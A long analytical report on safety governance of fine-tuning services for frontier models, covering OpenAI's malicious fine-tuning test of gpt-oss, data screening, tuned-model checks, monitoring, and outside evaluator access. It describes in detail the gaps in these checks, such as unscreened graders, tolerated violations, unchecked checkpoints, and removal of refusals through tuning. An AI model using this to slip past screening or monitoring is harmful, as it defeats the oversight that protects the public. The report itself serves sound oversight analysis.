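OpenAI opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning eight months before it published version 2, so the clause naming fine-tuning didn't yet apply. The clause did cover o4-mini, which became tunable about a month after version 2 came out, so OpenAI had to decide whether its existing reports on that model were still reasonably applicable. OpenAI limited access to verified organisations, which makes misuse less likely but doesn't reduce the capabilities an admitted customer can get through fine-tuning.

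If OpenAI publishes nothing in a case like this, outsiders can't tell what it decided. The company might have run a full reassessment and kept it private, the Safety Advisory Group might have concluded in a paragraph that the old reports still applied, or nobody might have raised the question. OpenAI documents the group's decisions and reasoning internally, and it publishes details of its assessments in system cards or other reports "when a model launches". Opening fine-tuning on an existing model isn't a model launch, so the lack of a published reassessment is very weak evidence that none was done. It still leaves customers and regulators with nothing to check, which a short public note on the decision would fix.

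Preference tuning probably adds little as a new method, because customers supply both the better and the worse answer and could already have trained on the better one. Adding reinforcement tuning to a model that already has supervised tuning would be different. Customers would no longer need to write good answers, and they could combine the two methods, as Cai and colleagues did. A developer should therefore compare a new method with those its last assessment covered, even if the model was already tunable.

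Nova Forge changes the methods available to customers and also lets them start from checkpoints that Amazon saved before post-training. An assessment of the finished Nova assistant, including its refusals, is a poor guide to what customers can make from those checkpoints. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Amazon promises safeguards when evaluations show that a model has crossed one of the company's critical thresholds. That commitment protects against misuse of the checkpoints only if the evaluations include models built from them.

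It is unclear who should reassess GPT-5, because OpenAI made the model and Microsoft runs the fine-tuning. OpenAI's clause covers changes in a model's "deployment conditions" and makes no exception for a partner's service, so the natural reading is that OpenAI should take Microsoft's service into account. OpenAI has the helpful-only versions and the original test results. Microsoft knows which graders and tools its customers can use, which partly determine how far those customers can get with fine-tuning. Each company could reasonably assume that the other had done the assessment.

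*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes Microsoft's risk levels, which rate a model Low for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it either doesn't respond to questions about such attacks or gives only public information. A model can therefore be rated Low because it refuses to answer. If Microsoft relied on a rating based on refusals and then let customers fine-tune the model, weaker refusals alone could make the rating wrong.

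Microsoft restricts GPT-5 training to approved customers. OpenAI recognises this kind of protection as "trust-based access", which rests on the claim that the people who get access won't use it to cause severe harm. Google can similarly skip a critical capability assessment for small, low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if its reviewers find the remaining risk acceptable. A small pilot might reasonably qualify for such an exemption, but the exemption should end when the company opens the programme to everyone, even if the model and training method stay the same.

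Closing a service only removes jobs from $J$, so it can't raise reachable capability and isn't a trigger. It doesn't make the old assessment obsolete either, because OpenAI's remaining customers can reach as much capability with a new GPT-4.1 job as they could before the closure began. Once they can no longer start jobs, only the tuned versions they have already made will be left. OpenAI could then test those models directly instead of guessing what customers might train next, though it would have only about a week before most of them shut down.

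## Testing a tuned version before access opens

A developer deciding whether to open fine-tuning access needs to assess models that no customer has trained yet. It can approximate them with a worst-case tuning test, in which it imagines the most dangerous customer it can plausibly expect, trains its own model as that customer would, and tests the result.

### Stand-ins for the worst customer

Stand-ins differ in elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out a model's full ability. The table lists four, from weakest to strongest. Testers who use a weaker one can miss abilities that a stronger one would reveal.

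| Model tested | Customer it represents | What its score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | Someone who only writes prompts | Anything the model refuses to do |
| Helpful-only model | Someone who removes refusals | Abilities that need examples or practice in the field |
| Model fine-tuned on the dangerous field | Someone with good example answers | Abilities beyond those of the people who wrote the answers |
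| Model trained in the field by reinforcement learning, with tools | Someone with good graders, software and a large budget | Missing knowledge, tasks that take long to grade, training methods nobody has tried |

Developers often already have a helpful-only model because they use one in release tests. Training in the dangerous field costs more, since specialists have to write the examples or build the graders. The order isn't strict, because supervised training can supply facts that reinforcement learning teaches poorly. A thorough developer would therefore try both.

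What a stand-in's score says about reachable capability depends on how the developer trained it. A test job $t$ is sure to give a lower bound on $R(M)$ only if customers could run it too, and the developer may use methods that they don't get. Let $K$ be all the jobs the developer could run, including every job in $J$. Then

$$R(M) \le \max_{k \in K} s(M_k) \quad \text{and} \quad s(M_t) \le \max_{k \in K} s(M_k)$$

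The developer's score and a customer's score both lie below the same ceiling, but either could be higher. To conclude that customers can't exceed $s(M_t)$, the developer has to argue that its own team did at least as well as any customer would. That is plausible if the team has better tools and more money, but it is a judgement about skill rather than a proof.

### The attacker OpenAI assumed

OpenAI ran a test of this kind in 2025, before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call the method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed that the attacker had technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the means to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

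The attacker's seven-figure budget is generous. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. Lack of expertise therefore does as much as lack of money to keep the attacker from building such a model.

The researchers made a helpful-only version of gpt-oss and then trained versions for biology and for cybersecurity, mainly by reinforcement learning. They left out AI self-improvement, the third kind of severe risk that OpenAI tracks, because the model was not close to the High capability level in that area and they thought further fine-tuning was unlikely to improve it much.

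The researchers mainly compared the tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. If the tuned gpt-oss did no better than o3, it should be below High as well. The researchers gave o3 no extra training in either field, so the comparison favoured gpt-oss.

### Biology results

OpenAI used four biology tests and compared the models with human experts.

| Test | Content | Expert baseline | Tuned gpt-oss |
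|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Written answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

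The untuned model scored 0% on the Gryphon questions because it refused them. A developer that tested only the untuned model would have recorded no ability on a test where the tuned version beat the expert baseline.

The tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on Tacit Knowledge and lower on the other three tests. Wallace and colleagues used a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, but in the model card, which covers the release version, o3 leads on Tacit Knowledge too. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web browsing.

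This is less reassuring the closer o3 itself was to High. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, notes that o3 was close to the threshold. It had beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests except ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. The case for placing the tuned gpt-oss below High therefore relied heavily on its weakness at that task.

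Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from browsing. Taking the most common answer from several attempts, which can also raise scores, did not help.

### Cybersecurity results

For cybersecurity, the researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver exploits deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text. They trained gpt-oss on easier challenges and tested it on professional-level ones. The tuned model did slightly better than the untuned one, but the difference was within the margin of error. In the model card, OpenAI reports that the tuned model scored three percentage points below o3 when each model got 12 attempts per challenge.

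The models also attempted five attacks on simulated computer networks. None completed any of them without hints.

Training probably added little because most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time, errors with tools and dropping promising approaches too early, rather than from refusals or missing information. The untuned gpt-oss never refused these tasks, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised training and software that let the model choose between several possible next steps, but neither added more than four percentage points.

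Repeated attempts could partly make up for the model's weakness. The researchers estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set at least once. Someone searching open-source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an attacker trying to go unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the tuned model was below High in both fields, and the company released the weights. The researchers acknowledge that they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Their training sets were fairly small, their software was basic, and they did not try to restore the biology knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the pre-training data.

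The study also compared gpt-oss with other open models and concluded that releasing it might add slightly to the biological capability already available. The researchers did not fine-tune the other models, so they probably understated what people could already do with them. They warn against relying on such comparisons alone, because a series of releases could move open models past the High threshold even if each added very little.

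### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI says it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers marked as urgent. METR made 17 of the 22, and counted eight of those as implemented and one as partly addressed.

Some of the changes affected the results directly. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI fixed it and retested all the models. It also added training material on laboratory mistakes, built TroubleshootingBench as a second test of the same skill, and separated failures due to refusals from those due to lack of ability. OpenAI rejected a recommendation to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria. It agreed that the test covers real laboratory work imperfectly, but said removing it would leave a major gap.

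The review was deliberately narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain, and METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that let OpenAI review its report before publication. METR says it made one material edit as a result, which did not change its conclusions.

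### From open weights to a hosted service

Customers of a hosted service have fewer options than the attacker in the gpt-oss study, and the developer can read their training data. A test that uses all of the developer's internal methods will therefore tend to overstate what customers can achieve. If the score is still well below the threshold, the developer has a good argument for opening the service that doesn't depend on screening.

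Other differences make the hosted case harder. A company's best hosted models are usually stronger than those whose weights it releases, so they may start closer to a threshold. A hosted service can also have thousands of customers trying different data and graders, while the developer's team tests only a few approaches. Hardly any of those customers will be looking for dangerous abilities, but as Wallace and colleagues point out, training for ordinary science or security work can produce them as a by-product. A biology company with a legitimate purpose and excellent data might increase a model's dangerous abilities more than the developer did in testing.

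A developer could run two tests. One would use only the methods that the service offers, and its score would be a lower bound on the capability customers could reach. The other would use everything the developer has, to give a pessimistic estimate. A large difference would mean that safety depends on the service's restrictions, so the developer should be careful about relaxing them later. Both tests should give the tuned model a browser and other tools, even if the service can't train with them, because customers can add tools afterwards.

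### What OpenAI reported for GPT-4o and o4-mini

OpenAI published its *GPT‑4o System Card* in August 2024, the same month it opened the model to fine-tuning. The company says its tests for severe risks included "custom training where relevant", but doesn't explain what training each test involved. For biology, it randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions using the internet, GPT-4o or a helpful-only research version of GPT-4o, trained to answer dangerous questions without refusing. Helpful-only models are the second-weakest stand-in in the table above. OpenAI rated GPT-4o's biological risk as low.

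OpenAI (2025) used similar methods for its o3 and o4-mini system card, published that April, about a month before customers could fine-tune o4-mini. The company made helpful-only versions and tried different prompts and supporting software. The card's biology and cybersecurity sections compare launch versions with helpful-only ones, some with browsing and some without. The card doesn't report a version trained specifically for biology or hacking, or one tuned through the fine-tuning service for customers.

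The omission matters more for o4-mini than for GPT-4o. OpenAI placed o4-mini below High but wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. When a model is that close to a threshold, even a modest gain from fine-tuning could be important.

OpenAI later ran a worst-case test on a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini and gave METR preliminary results and transcripts before releasing gpt-oss. METR's review and the gpt-oss model card both mention the tuned model but don't give its scores or the date of the tests, so OpenAI may have run them after customers could fine-tune o4-mini.

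The gpt-oss results are indirect evidence about o4-mini. The two models perform similarly on general tests, and Wallace and colleagues found that their helpful-only versions also perform similarly on biology tests. A worst-case o4-mini might therefore also have performed about as well as o3. This evidence is weaker than o4-mini's own scores would be, and it doesn't extend to GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

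### Whether release tests already cover later tuning

A developer might argue that thorough elicitation before release makes a separate tuning test unnecessary. The gpt-oss study supports this argument. A helpful-only model with a browser would have achieved most of the gains in biology, and training for cybersecurity added almost nothing. The researchers had expected no dramatic improvement, because gpt-oss had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning before release. If other reasoning models are similar, customers may gain little by training them in the same way.

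But OpenAI had to do the extra training to find out how little it added. The result may not apply to a model such as GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model and so could gain more from reinforcement learning, or to fields where a customer has much better data than the developer. Experiments on recovering hidden abilities also give reason for caution, since a few good examples sometimes brought out far more than ordinary prompts did.

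OpenAI holds that a single round of elicitation isn't enough. In its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, it treats the result as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use and misuse, because elicitation techniques and supporting software keep improving. OpenAI had already named further fine-tuning in the o4-mini system card as a way to exceed its test results.

A lower-bound score could be one point below the true value or 30. After a strong worst-case tuning test, the developer needs to leave room only for measurement error and later improvements. If its tests stopped at a helpful-only model, it also has to leave room for whatever training in the field might add, which it hasn't measured.

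### A worked safety margin

To see how a safety margin works, suppose, with invented numbers, that the capability threshold on a test is 70%. The released model scores 52%, the worst-case tuned version scores 61%, and each score has an error of five points either way. If $T$ is the threshold, $s$ the score and $e$ the error, the room left for later gains is

$$T - (s + e)$$

For the released model this is 70 − 57 = 13 points. For the tuned version it is 70 − 66 = 4 points.

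If the developer requires a ten-point margin below the threshold to allow for better prompts, tools and training methods, the released model passes and the tuned version fails. The developer could then reasonably sell access to the model, but it would need stronger safeguards before opening fine-tuning. It could restrict the training methods, admit only vetted customers or apply the protections it would require above the threshold. OpenAI describes doing something like the last of these, treating models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

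Many real tests have too few questions to keep the error to five points. At a score of 61%, a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus five points requires about 370 questions if the model answers each one once. TroubleshootingBench has 52 in the set that OpenAI used to compare models with experts, which would make the error about 13 points. The tuned version's range would then extend to 74% and include the threshold. Repeated attempts would make the score on those 52 questions more precise, but couldn't correct for an unrepresentative choice of questions. The ten-point reserve has to be separate from $e$ because more questions reduce the statistical error but can't compensate for a developer that trained its stand-in badly.

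Outsiders can't do this calculation for OpenAI, because they don't know $T$. METR asked OpenAI to give clear criteria for High and justify them. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement based on test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. It later told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or explain how it had registered them.

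OpenAI has a point that no single test score can establish whether a novice could make a weapon. But if a company keeps its threshold private, outsiders have little assurance that it won't move the threshold after a disappointing result. As a compromise, METR suggests that developers update their thresholds regularly and show each version to the public or to outside reviewers before testing begins.

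### Fine-tuning access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators could check a developer's stand-in by training their own. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort evaluators' access to a model into three levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With black-box access, evaluators prompt the model, or perhaps a helpful-only version of it, and read the outputs. Grey-box access also lets them fine-tune the model on their own unfiltered data and see part of its internal calculations. White-box access lets them see all of those calculations and choose the loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce.

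Charnock and colleagues combine these depths with the information and time that evaluators receive to define three access levels, which they relate to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. They read the code as requiring at least Level 1, which doesn't include fine-tuning. Fine-tuning access starts at Level 2, which they equate with the current state of the art.

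Charnock and colleagues suggest that Level 1 access might suit minor updates to an existing model. A company could easily classify the opening of a fine-tuning service as a minor update, since the base model's weights stay the same. Evaluators would then only be able to prompt a model that paying customers could train. The researchers do say that giving evaluators fine-tuning access is especially valuable when users can tune the model, as with GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure platform. They report that the AI Evaluator Forum recommends that developers give evaluators this access in all such cases.

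Evaluators couldn't solve the problem by buying the ordinary fine-tuning service. A serious test of biological capability needs training data that the developer's screening should reject, so they would learn more about the screening than about the model. To match what reinforcement fine-tuning customers can do, evaluators would also need to use their own graders. The taxonomy lists custom data and custom loss functions but not graders.

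If evaluators get this access, their training data or methods for getting round safeguards could leak, and a malicious evaluator could misuse the model. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and using legal agreements and access controls. They consider Level 2 clearly feasible for companies.

Time may be a bigger obstacle. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation company Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team that has to gather specialist data, train a model and test it could do very little in a week.

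In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI trained the worst-case model itself, METR reviewed the method, and SecureBio helped test the result. This arrangement means a company doesn't have to let outsiders train its model, but the evaluators have to trust that the company trained the test version as hard as a determined customer would.

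## Screening customers' data and checking each tuned model

A developer runs a worst-case tuning test once, before it opens the service. When customers then submit their own jobs, the developer relies mostly on automated checks. Data screening reviews the training data before training begins, and a tuned-model check tests the finished model before the customer may use it. OpenAI and Microsoft have both documented their checks. Microsoft needs its own checks even for OpenAI's models, because it runs those models on its own systems and promises customers that OpenAI won't see their training data, prompts or outputs.

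### Who may start a job

OpenAI let only verified organisations train o4-mini. Verification apparently required an identity document, since one developer who replied to the announcement was unwilling to provide government ID. In the same announcement, OpenAI opened supervised tuning of GPT-4.1 nano without mentioning verification. An identity check gives OpenAI someone to hold responsible but doesn't show what that person plans to do with the model.

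Microsoft lets customers fine-tune GPT-5 by invitation only. For its other OpenAI models, a customer needs a subscription to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and the right permissions. Under the rules in Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, ordinary users can train a model, but only owners can deploy it. Customers assign these roles to their own staff, so the rule might stop a careless employee but not a malicious company.

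### Screening the training files

OpenAI begins safety screening when customers start a fine-tuning job, not when they upload the file. In its guide to reinforcement fine-tuning, OpenAI says it automatically screens both training and test files, and that customers can reuse a file that has passed without waiting again. Error messages that customers have posted show that OpenAI also screens files for supervised fine-tuning.

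OpenAI rejects a fine-tuning file that contains "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or is meant to make the model produce such content, according to an error message quoted in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. "Too many" implies that OpenAI tolerates some violations, but the message doesn't give the limit or identify the offending examples.

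Any automated screen will wrongly flag some harmless examples, so it has to accept files that contain some flagged examples. Suppose, for illustration, that a screen wrongly flags one harmless example in 200. A harmless file of 100 examples then has a 39% chance of containing at least one flagged example, and a harmless file of 50,000 contains about 250. If the screen rejected every file with a flag, almost no large file would pass. But a screen that tolerates flagged examples will also let some harmful ones through.

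According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, a fine-tuning job fails if the customer's data contains violent, sexual, hateful or unfair, or self-harm content above a set severity. The customer gets a message naming the kinds of harm found and doesn't pay for the failed job. Customers can't change the thresholds, even if Microsoft has let them adjust the content filters on their other models.

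### What there is to screen in each method

How much a screen can learn from a customer's files depends on the training method.

| Method | In the customer's files | Outside those files |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Prompts and the answers to learn | Nothing |
| Preference | Prompts, each with a better and a worse answer | Nothing |
| Reinforcement | Prompts and any reference answers for the grader | The grader and the model's own answers |

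A screen for supervised fine-tuning data has to distinguish prompts from answers, because a harmful prompt can have a good answer. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on hateful content*, a developer wanted to train a model to write replies that undermine hate speech. Every prompt therefore contained hate speech, and OpenAI blocked the file under the "hate" category. The error message recommended removing the flagged examples, which would have left nothing to train on.

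Screening preference files also requires checking which answer in each pair the customer marked as better, because a customer who wants a model to avoid insults may supply an insulting answer as the worse of the two.

In reinforcement tuning, the customer's file may contain no answers, because the model writes its own during training. A complete screen would therefore cover the prompts, any reference answers, the grader and the model's answers.

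Graders are also harder to screen than text. Moderation systems can recognise hateful or violent writing, but a reviewer judging a scoring program has to work out what kind of answer would score well. Microsoft is privately testing endpoint graders, and if the customer runs the server, Microsoft may not be able to read the scoring rule at all.

OpenAI and Microsoft describe screening the data files, but neither mentions screening graders or sampled answers in its guide to reinforcement tuning. Microsoft limits grader programs to 256 kilobytes of code and two minutes of running time, with no network access. These limits protect Microsoft's computers but don't restrict what the grader rewards.

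Both companies could screen the sampled answers. At each validation step, OpenAI combines the prompts, the model's answers and the grader's scores into a record that the customer can inspect. An automated reviewer could read the same record and stop a job if the answers were becoming dangerous. OpenAI may already do this without saying so.

### Pauses and saved versions

OpenAI and Microsoft both let customers pause a fine-tuning job and use the model as it stands, but each company runs its safety checks on the paused version first.

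OpenAI describes assessing "the resulting model" once a job is complete, but doesn't say in its guides whether it also checks each checkpoint saved during training. If it checks only the final version, a customer could end up using a checkpoint that behaves differently from the model OpenAI tested.

Microsoft automatically pauses reinforcement fine-tuning jobs when training and grading have cost $5,000. The pause protects the customer's budget and isn't a safety limit, since the customer can resume the job and spend as much as they like.

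### OpenAI's 13 categories

When training ends, OpenAI checks the tuned model's behaviour in 13 categories. OpenAI uses the same list for supervised and reinforcement tuning.

| Subject | OpenAI's categories |
|---|---|
| Hate and harassment | hate, hate/threatening, harassment/threatening |
| Self-harm | self-harm/intent, self-harm/instructions |
| Sexual content | sexual, sexual/minors |
| Violence | violence |
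| Illegal acts | illicit |
| Sensitive data | sensitive, highly-sensitive |
| Other policy violations | advice, propaganda |

OpenAI gives a usable definition for nine of these. "Illicit", for example, covers advice or instructions on committing illegal acts, such as how to shoplift. OpenAI defines the last four in the table only by reference to its policies, so it is hard to tell exactly what they cover.

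Each category has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many of the examples it evaluates in any one category fail. If $n_c$ is the number of examples in category $c$, $f_c$ the number that fail and $\tau_c$ the largest share allowed to fail, OpenAI blocks the model when

$$\frac{f_c}{n_c} > \tau_c$$

for at least one category. A model that does well in 12 categories and badly in one is still blocked.

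OpenAI doesn't publish the thresholds, the number of examples or the prompts it uses. Publishing the thresholds might help a malicious customer aim just below them, but without them outsiders can't tell how strict the check is.

The number of examples matters because chance affects the result. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that OpenAI evaluates 100 answers in a category and allows up to five to be harmful. A model that gives harmful answers 3% of the time would be within the limit on average, but the check would block it about 8% of the time. A model that gives them 10% of the time would pass about 6% of the time. Checking 13 categories also makes false alarms more common. If a harmless model had an independent 2% chance of failing each category, it would have a 23% chance of failing at least one.

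As far as OpenAI describes it, the rule also counts failures without weighing their severity. Directions for shoplifting and for making a nerve agent would each count as one failed example under "illicit".

### What the tuned model will say and what it can do

None of the 13 categories measures biological, chemical or cyber ability. "Illicit" comes closest, because a model that gave instructions for making a weapon or breaking into a network would presumably fail it. "Advice" might cover such instructions too, depending on the policies behind it. But both categories concern whether the model gives forbidden help, and neither appears to test whether the help would work.

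Suppose a biotechnology company trains a model on its own laboratory records, and the model becomes better than most specialists at finding mistakes in experiments. It still refuses questions about weapons and writes nothing hateful, sexual or violent. Its results in all 13 categories could stay the same even if its score on a test such as TroubleshootingBench rose sharply. A model that gave confident but nonsensical answers to every question about explosives would probably fail the check, even though it would be little help to someone building a bomb.

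OpenAI's check therefore tests what the tuned model will say. It can catch weakened refusals, including those caused by harmless training data that would normally pass data screening. It may also catch emergent misalignment, if the test prompts happen to bring it out. But it doesn't measure what the tuned model can do, so it doesn't update the capability assessment OpenAI made on the base model.

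### After a failed check

If a tuned model fails, OpenAI tells the customer which categories it failed. Customers can also retrieve the results through OpenAI's programming interface and use them to decide what to change in the training data. OpenAI recommends its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, as a guide to writing additional training examples.

OpenAI also advises customers to test tuned models themselves, since its categories don't cover every use. Its own testing tool, the Evals platform, will close before the training service does. Under OpenAI's retirement schedule, existing tests become read-only from 31 October 2026 and the platform closes on 30 November. OpenAI directs customers to another testing tool, Promptfoo.

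### Microsoft's check and the record it keeps

Microsoft tests the tuned model by simulating conversations with it. It looks for the same four kinds of harm that it screens for in the training data, and refuses to release a model that produces harmful content above an acceptable rate, which it doesn't publish. Microsoft checks for fewer kinds of harm than OpenAI and has no separate category for illegal acts, so its check is even less of a test of dangerous ability.

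The simulation might work like the safety evaluations that Microsoft offers for customers' own applications. In those evaluations, a specially tuned GPT-4o writes hostile prompts, and a second GPT-4o rates the risk of each answer from very low to high. Microsoft says that the tuned-model check uses Azure's built-in risk and safety metrics, so the two are probably similar.

Microsoft's description of the check names only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4. But a Microsoft data-protection document last revised in October 2025 describes safety evaluations of tuned models without limiting them to those three, so the company probably checks tuned versions of o4-mini and GPT-5 as well.

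Microsoft runs the check in a private workspace in the customer's region, doesn't store training data for it, and logs only whether the model is "deployable or not deployable". This helps customers such as hospitals and banks, which might not want a supplier to keep transcripts from a model trained on confidential records.

As a result, Microsoft can't learn much from past checks. If it decided that a threshold had been too lax, it couldn't look up which models had only just passed, and would have to test the models again. An outside auditor couldn't use the log to judge how well the check works either. The training data may still exist, because Microsoft stores uploaded files in the customer's own Azure account, but the customer can delete them at any time.

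### Monitoring the model in use

Once a tuned model is in use, Microsoft's content filters check prompts and answers in real time, as they do for base models. A separate system looks for patterns that suggest repeated abuse. When it finds them, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and the model's answers for review. Another AI model usually reviews the sample, and authorised Microsoft employees also review it if necessary. Microsoft can then restrict or suspend the customer's access.

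If Microsoft approves a customer's request for modified monitoring, it doesn't store that customer's prompts and answers for human review, though automated review may continue. If the automated review finds signs of serious or repeated abuse, Microsoft may ask the customer to accept human review again.

Monitoring is the only stage that deals with what people ask the tuned model. A laboratory's training file might be legitimate and its model pass every check, yet an employee could still misuse the model later. OpenAI doesn't describe monitoring in its two fine-tuning guides.

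### Published accuracy scores

The best published figures on the accuracy of OpenAI's moderation are for its public moderation model, which developers can use for free to check text and images. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives scores for each category, measured on public data when the model came out in September 2024.

The scores combine precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the model flags. A stricter setting, which flags more texts, usually raises recall and lowers precision. OpenAI reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. A perfect model scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about the same as the share of harmful texts in the test, for example 0.1 if a tenth of the texts are harmful.

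On text, the model scored 0.950 for sexual content and 0.875 for violence, but only 0.747 for "illicit", 0.673 for instructions on self-harm and 0.637 for threatening harassment. The share of content it misses depends on where OpenAI sets the threshold, so a score of 0.747 doesn't mean that it misses a quarter of illicit content. The scores also aren't strictly comparable across categories, because even random guessing scores lower on rarer kinds of content. Still, the model seems worse at detecting illicit instructions than sexual content, and illicit instructions are more relevant to severe harm.

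The tuned-model check shares nine categories with the public model. The check's other four categories, "advice", "propaganda" and the two kinds of sensitive data, have no published scores.

These scores may not apply to fine-tuning, because OpenAI may use a different system there. When it opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in 2023, OpenAI said it passed training data through the public moderation model of the time and a second system powered by GPT-4. It hasn't said in its current guides what it uses now.

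### Reports of false alarms

Developers' complaints also suggest that OpenAI's screen for training files differs from its public moderation model. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer said OpenAI rejected a file even after they removed the 17 of its 900 examples that the public model flagged. Another developer said OpenAI had also accepted some examples for training that the public model flagged.

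The same thread began with an academic who wanted GPT-4o mini to classify political discourse. OpenAI had accepted the task for GPT-3.5 but rejected it for the newer model. The academic then tried SemEval 2018, a public collection of tweets that researchers use to test whether models can recognise a writer's position on an issue. OpenAI rejected that too. Its support staff suggested removing the problematic examples, but this would have made the results impossible to compare with earlier ones.

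In the thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, a developer described a data set that OpenAI accepted for GPT-3.5 but rejected for the GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models. OpenAI may apply stricter rules to more capable models, which would be sensible, but nobody from the company confirmed this in the thread.

Microsoft's customers have had similar trouble. In *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, a customer removed the conversations that OpenAI's public moderation model flagged, but the fine-tuning job still failed Microsoft's checks. Some of the data came from films and television programmes, and the customer acknowledged that these could contain a lot of language that moderation systems flag. Microsoft didn't identify the rows that caused the failure.

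The tuned-model check can also give different results for the same data. One developer trained GPT-4.1 mini to plan data analyses, and the model passed. When the developer later repeated the job with the same data, settings and random seed, the new model failed. Someone replied in the thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again. Such an update suggests a fault or an unintended change in the check, although a model close to a threshold could also pass once and fail the next time by chance.

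Developers' complaints about rejected fine-tuning files are anecdotal. Developers whose files pass have no reason to post about it, so the threads can't show how often false alarms occur. Readers can't inspect most of the files, and some may have contained real violations that their owners overlooked. The complaints do consistently show that customers get too little information to correct a rejected file. Some split their data into pieces and submit them one at a time to find the problem.

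### Misses

A screen that often raises false alarms may still miss much of the harmful training, because the two kinds of error can involve completely different content. For example, a system that flags rude political tweets may be poor at recognising dangerous biology. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) notes that research has found data screening and tuned-model checks can both miss harmful training. OpenAI and Microsoft give no figures in their fine-tuning documentation for how often their own checks miss it.

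## How much weight screening can bear in a risk judgement

If harmful training gets past a developer's checks, how much that matters depends on why the developer thinks its model is safe enough to offer.

### Lack of ability and safeguards

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer can argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, which Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) call an inability safety case, or that the model has the ability but safeguards keep the risk low. Their paper, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, works through an example of the second kind for a hypothetical assistant that could meaningfully help someone cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards.

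An inability case for a model that customers can fine-tune has to show that reachable capability, $R(M)$, is below the threshold. Screening rarely helps, because $R(M)$ is a maximum. If a hundred possible jobs would take a model over the threshold and the screen would stop 99 of them, the remaining job still puts $R(M)$ over the threshold. The same screen could matter a great deal in an argument based on safeguards, since it might stop most of the dangerous jobs that customers submit.

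Limits that the service enforces mechanically are more useful to an inability case than screens that have to judge the meaning of a text, because mechanical limits exclude some jobs with certainty. For example, if customers can't connect their own graders, $J$ contains no jobs that depend on one, so $R(M)$ may be lower.

An inability case therefore has to rest mainly on worst-case tuning tests. In its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the second version, says OpenAI ignored the fine-tuning part of that promise. OpenAI later ran a test of this kind in its study of gpt-oss.

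### Why stronger base models depend more on screening

According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), even the company's most advanced models weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, with or without safeguards, though it expected that to change soon. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published the following month, explains that the company released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

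The table shows how the role of screening changes as models improve, using invented scores and a threshold of 60.

| Released model | Best tuned version | What keeps the risk of severe harm low | What screening adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45 | Lack of ability | Very little |
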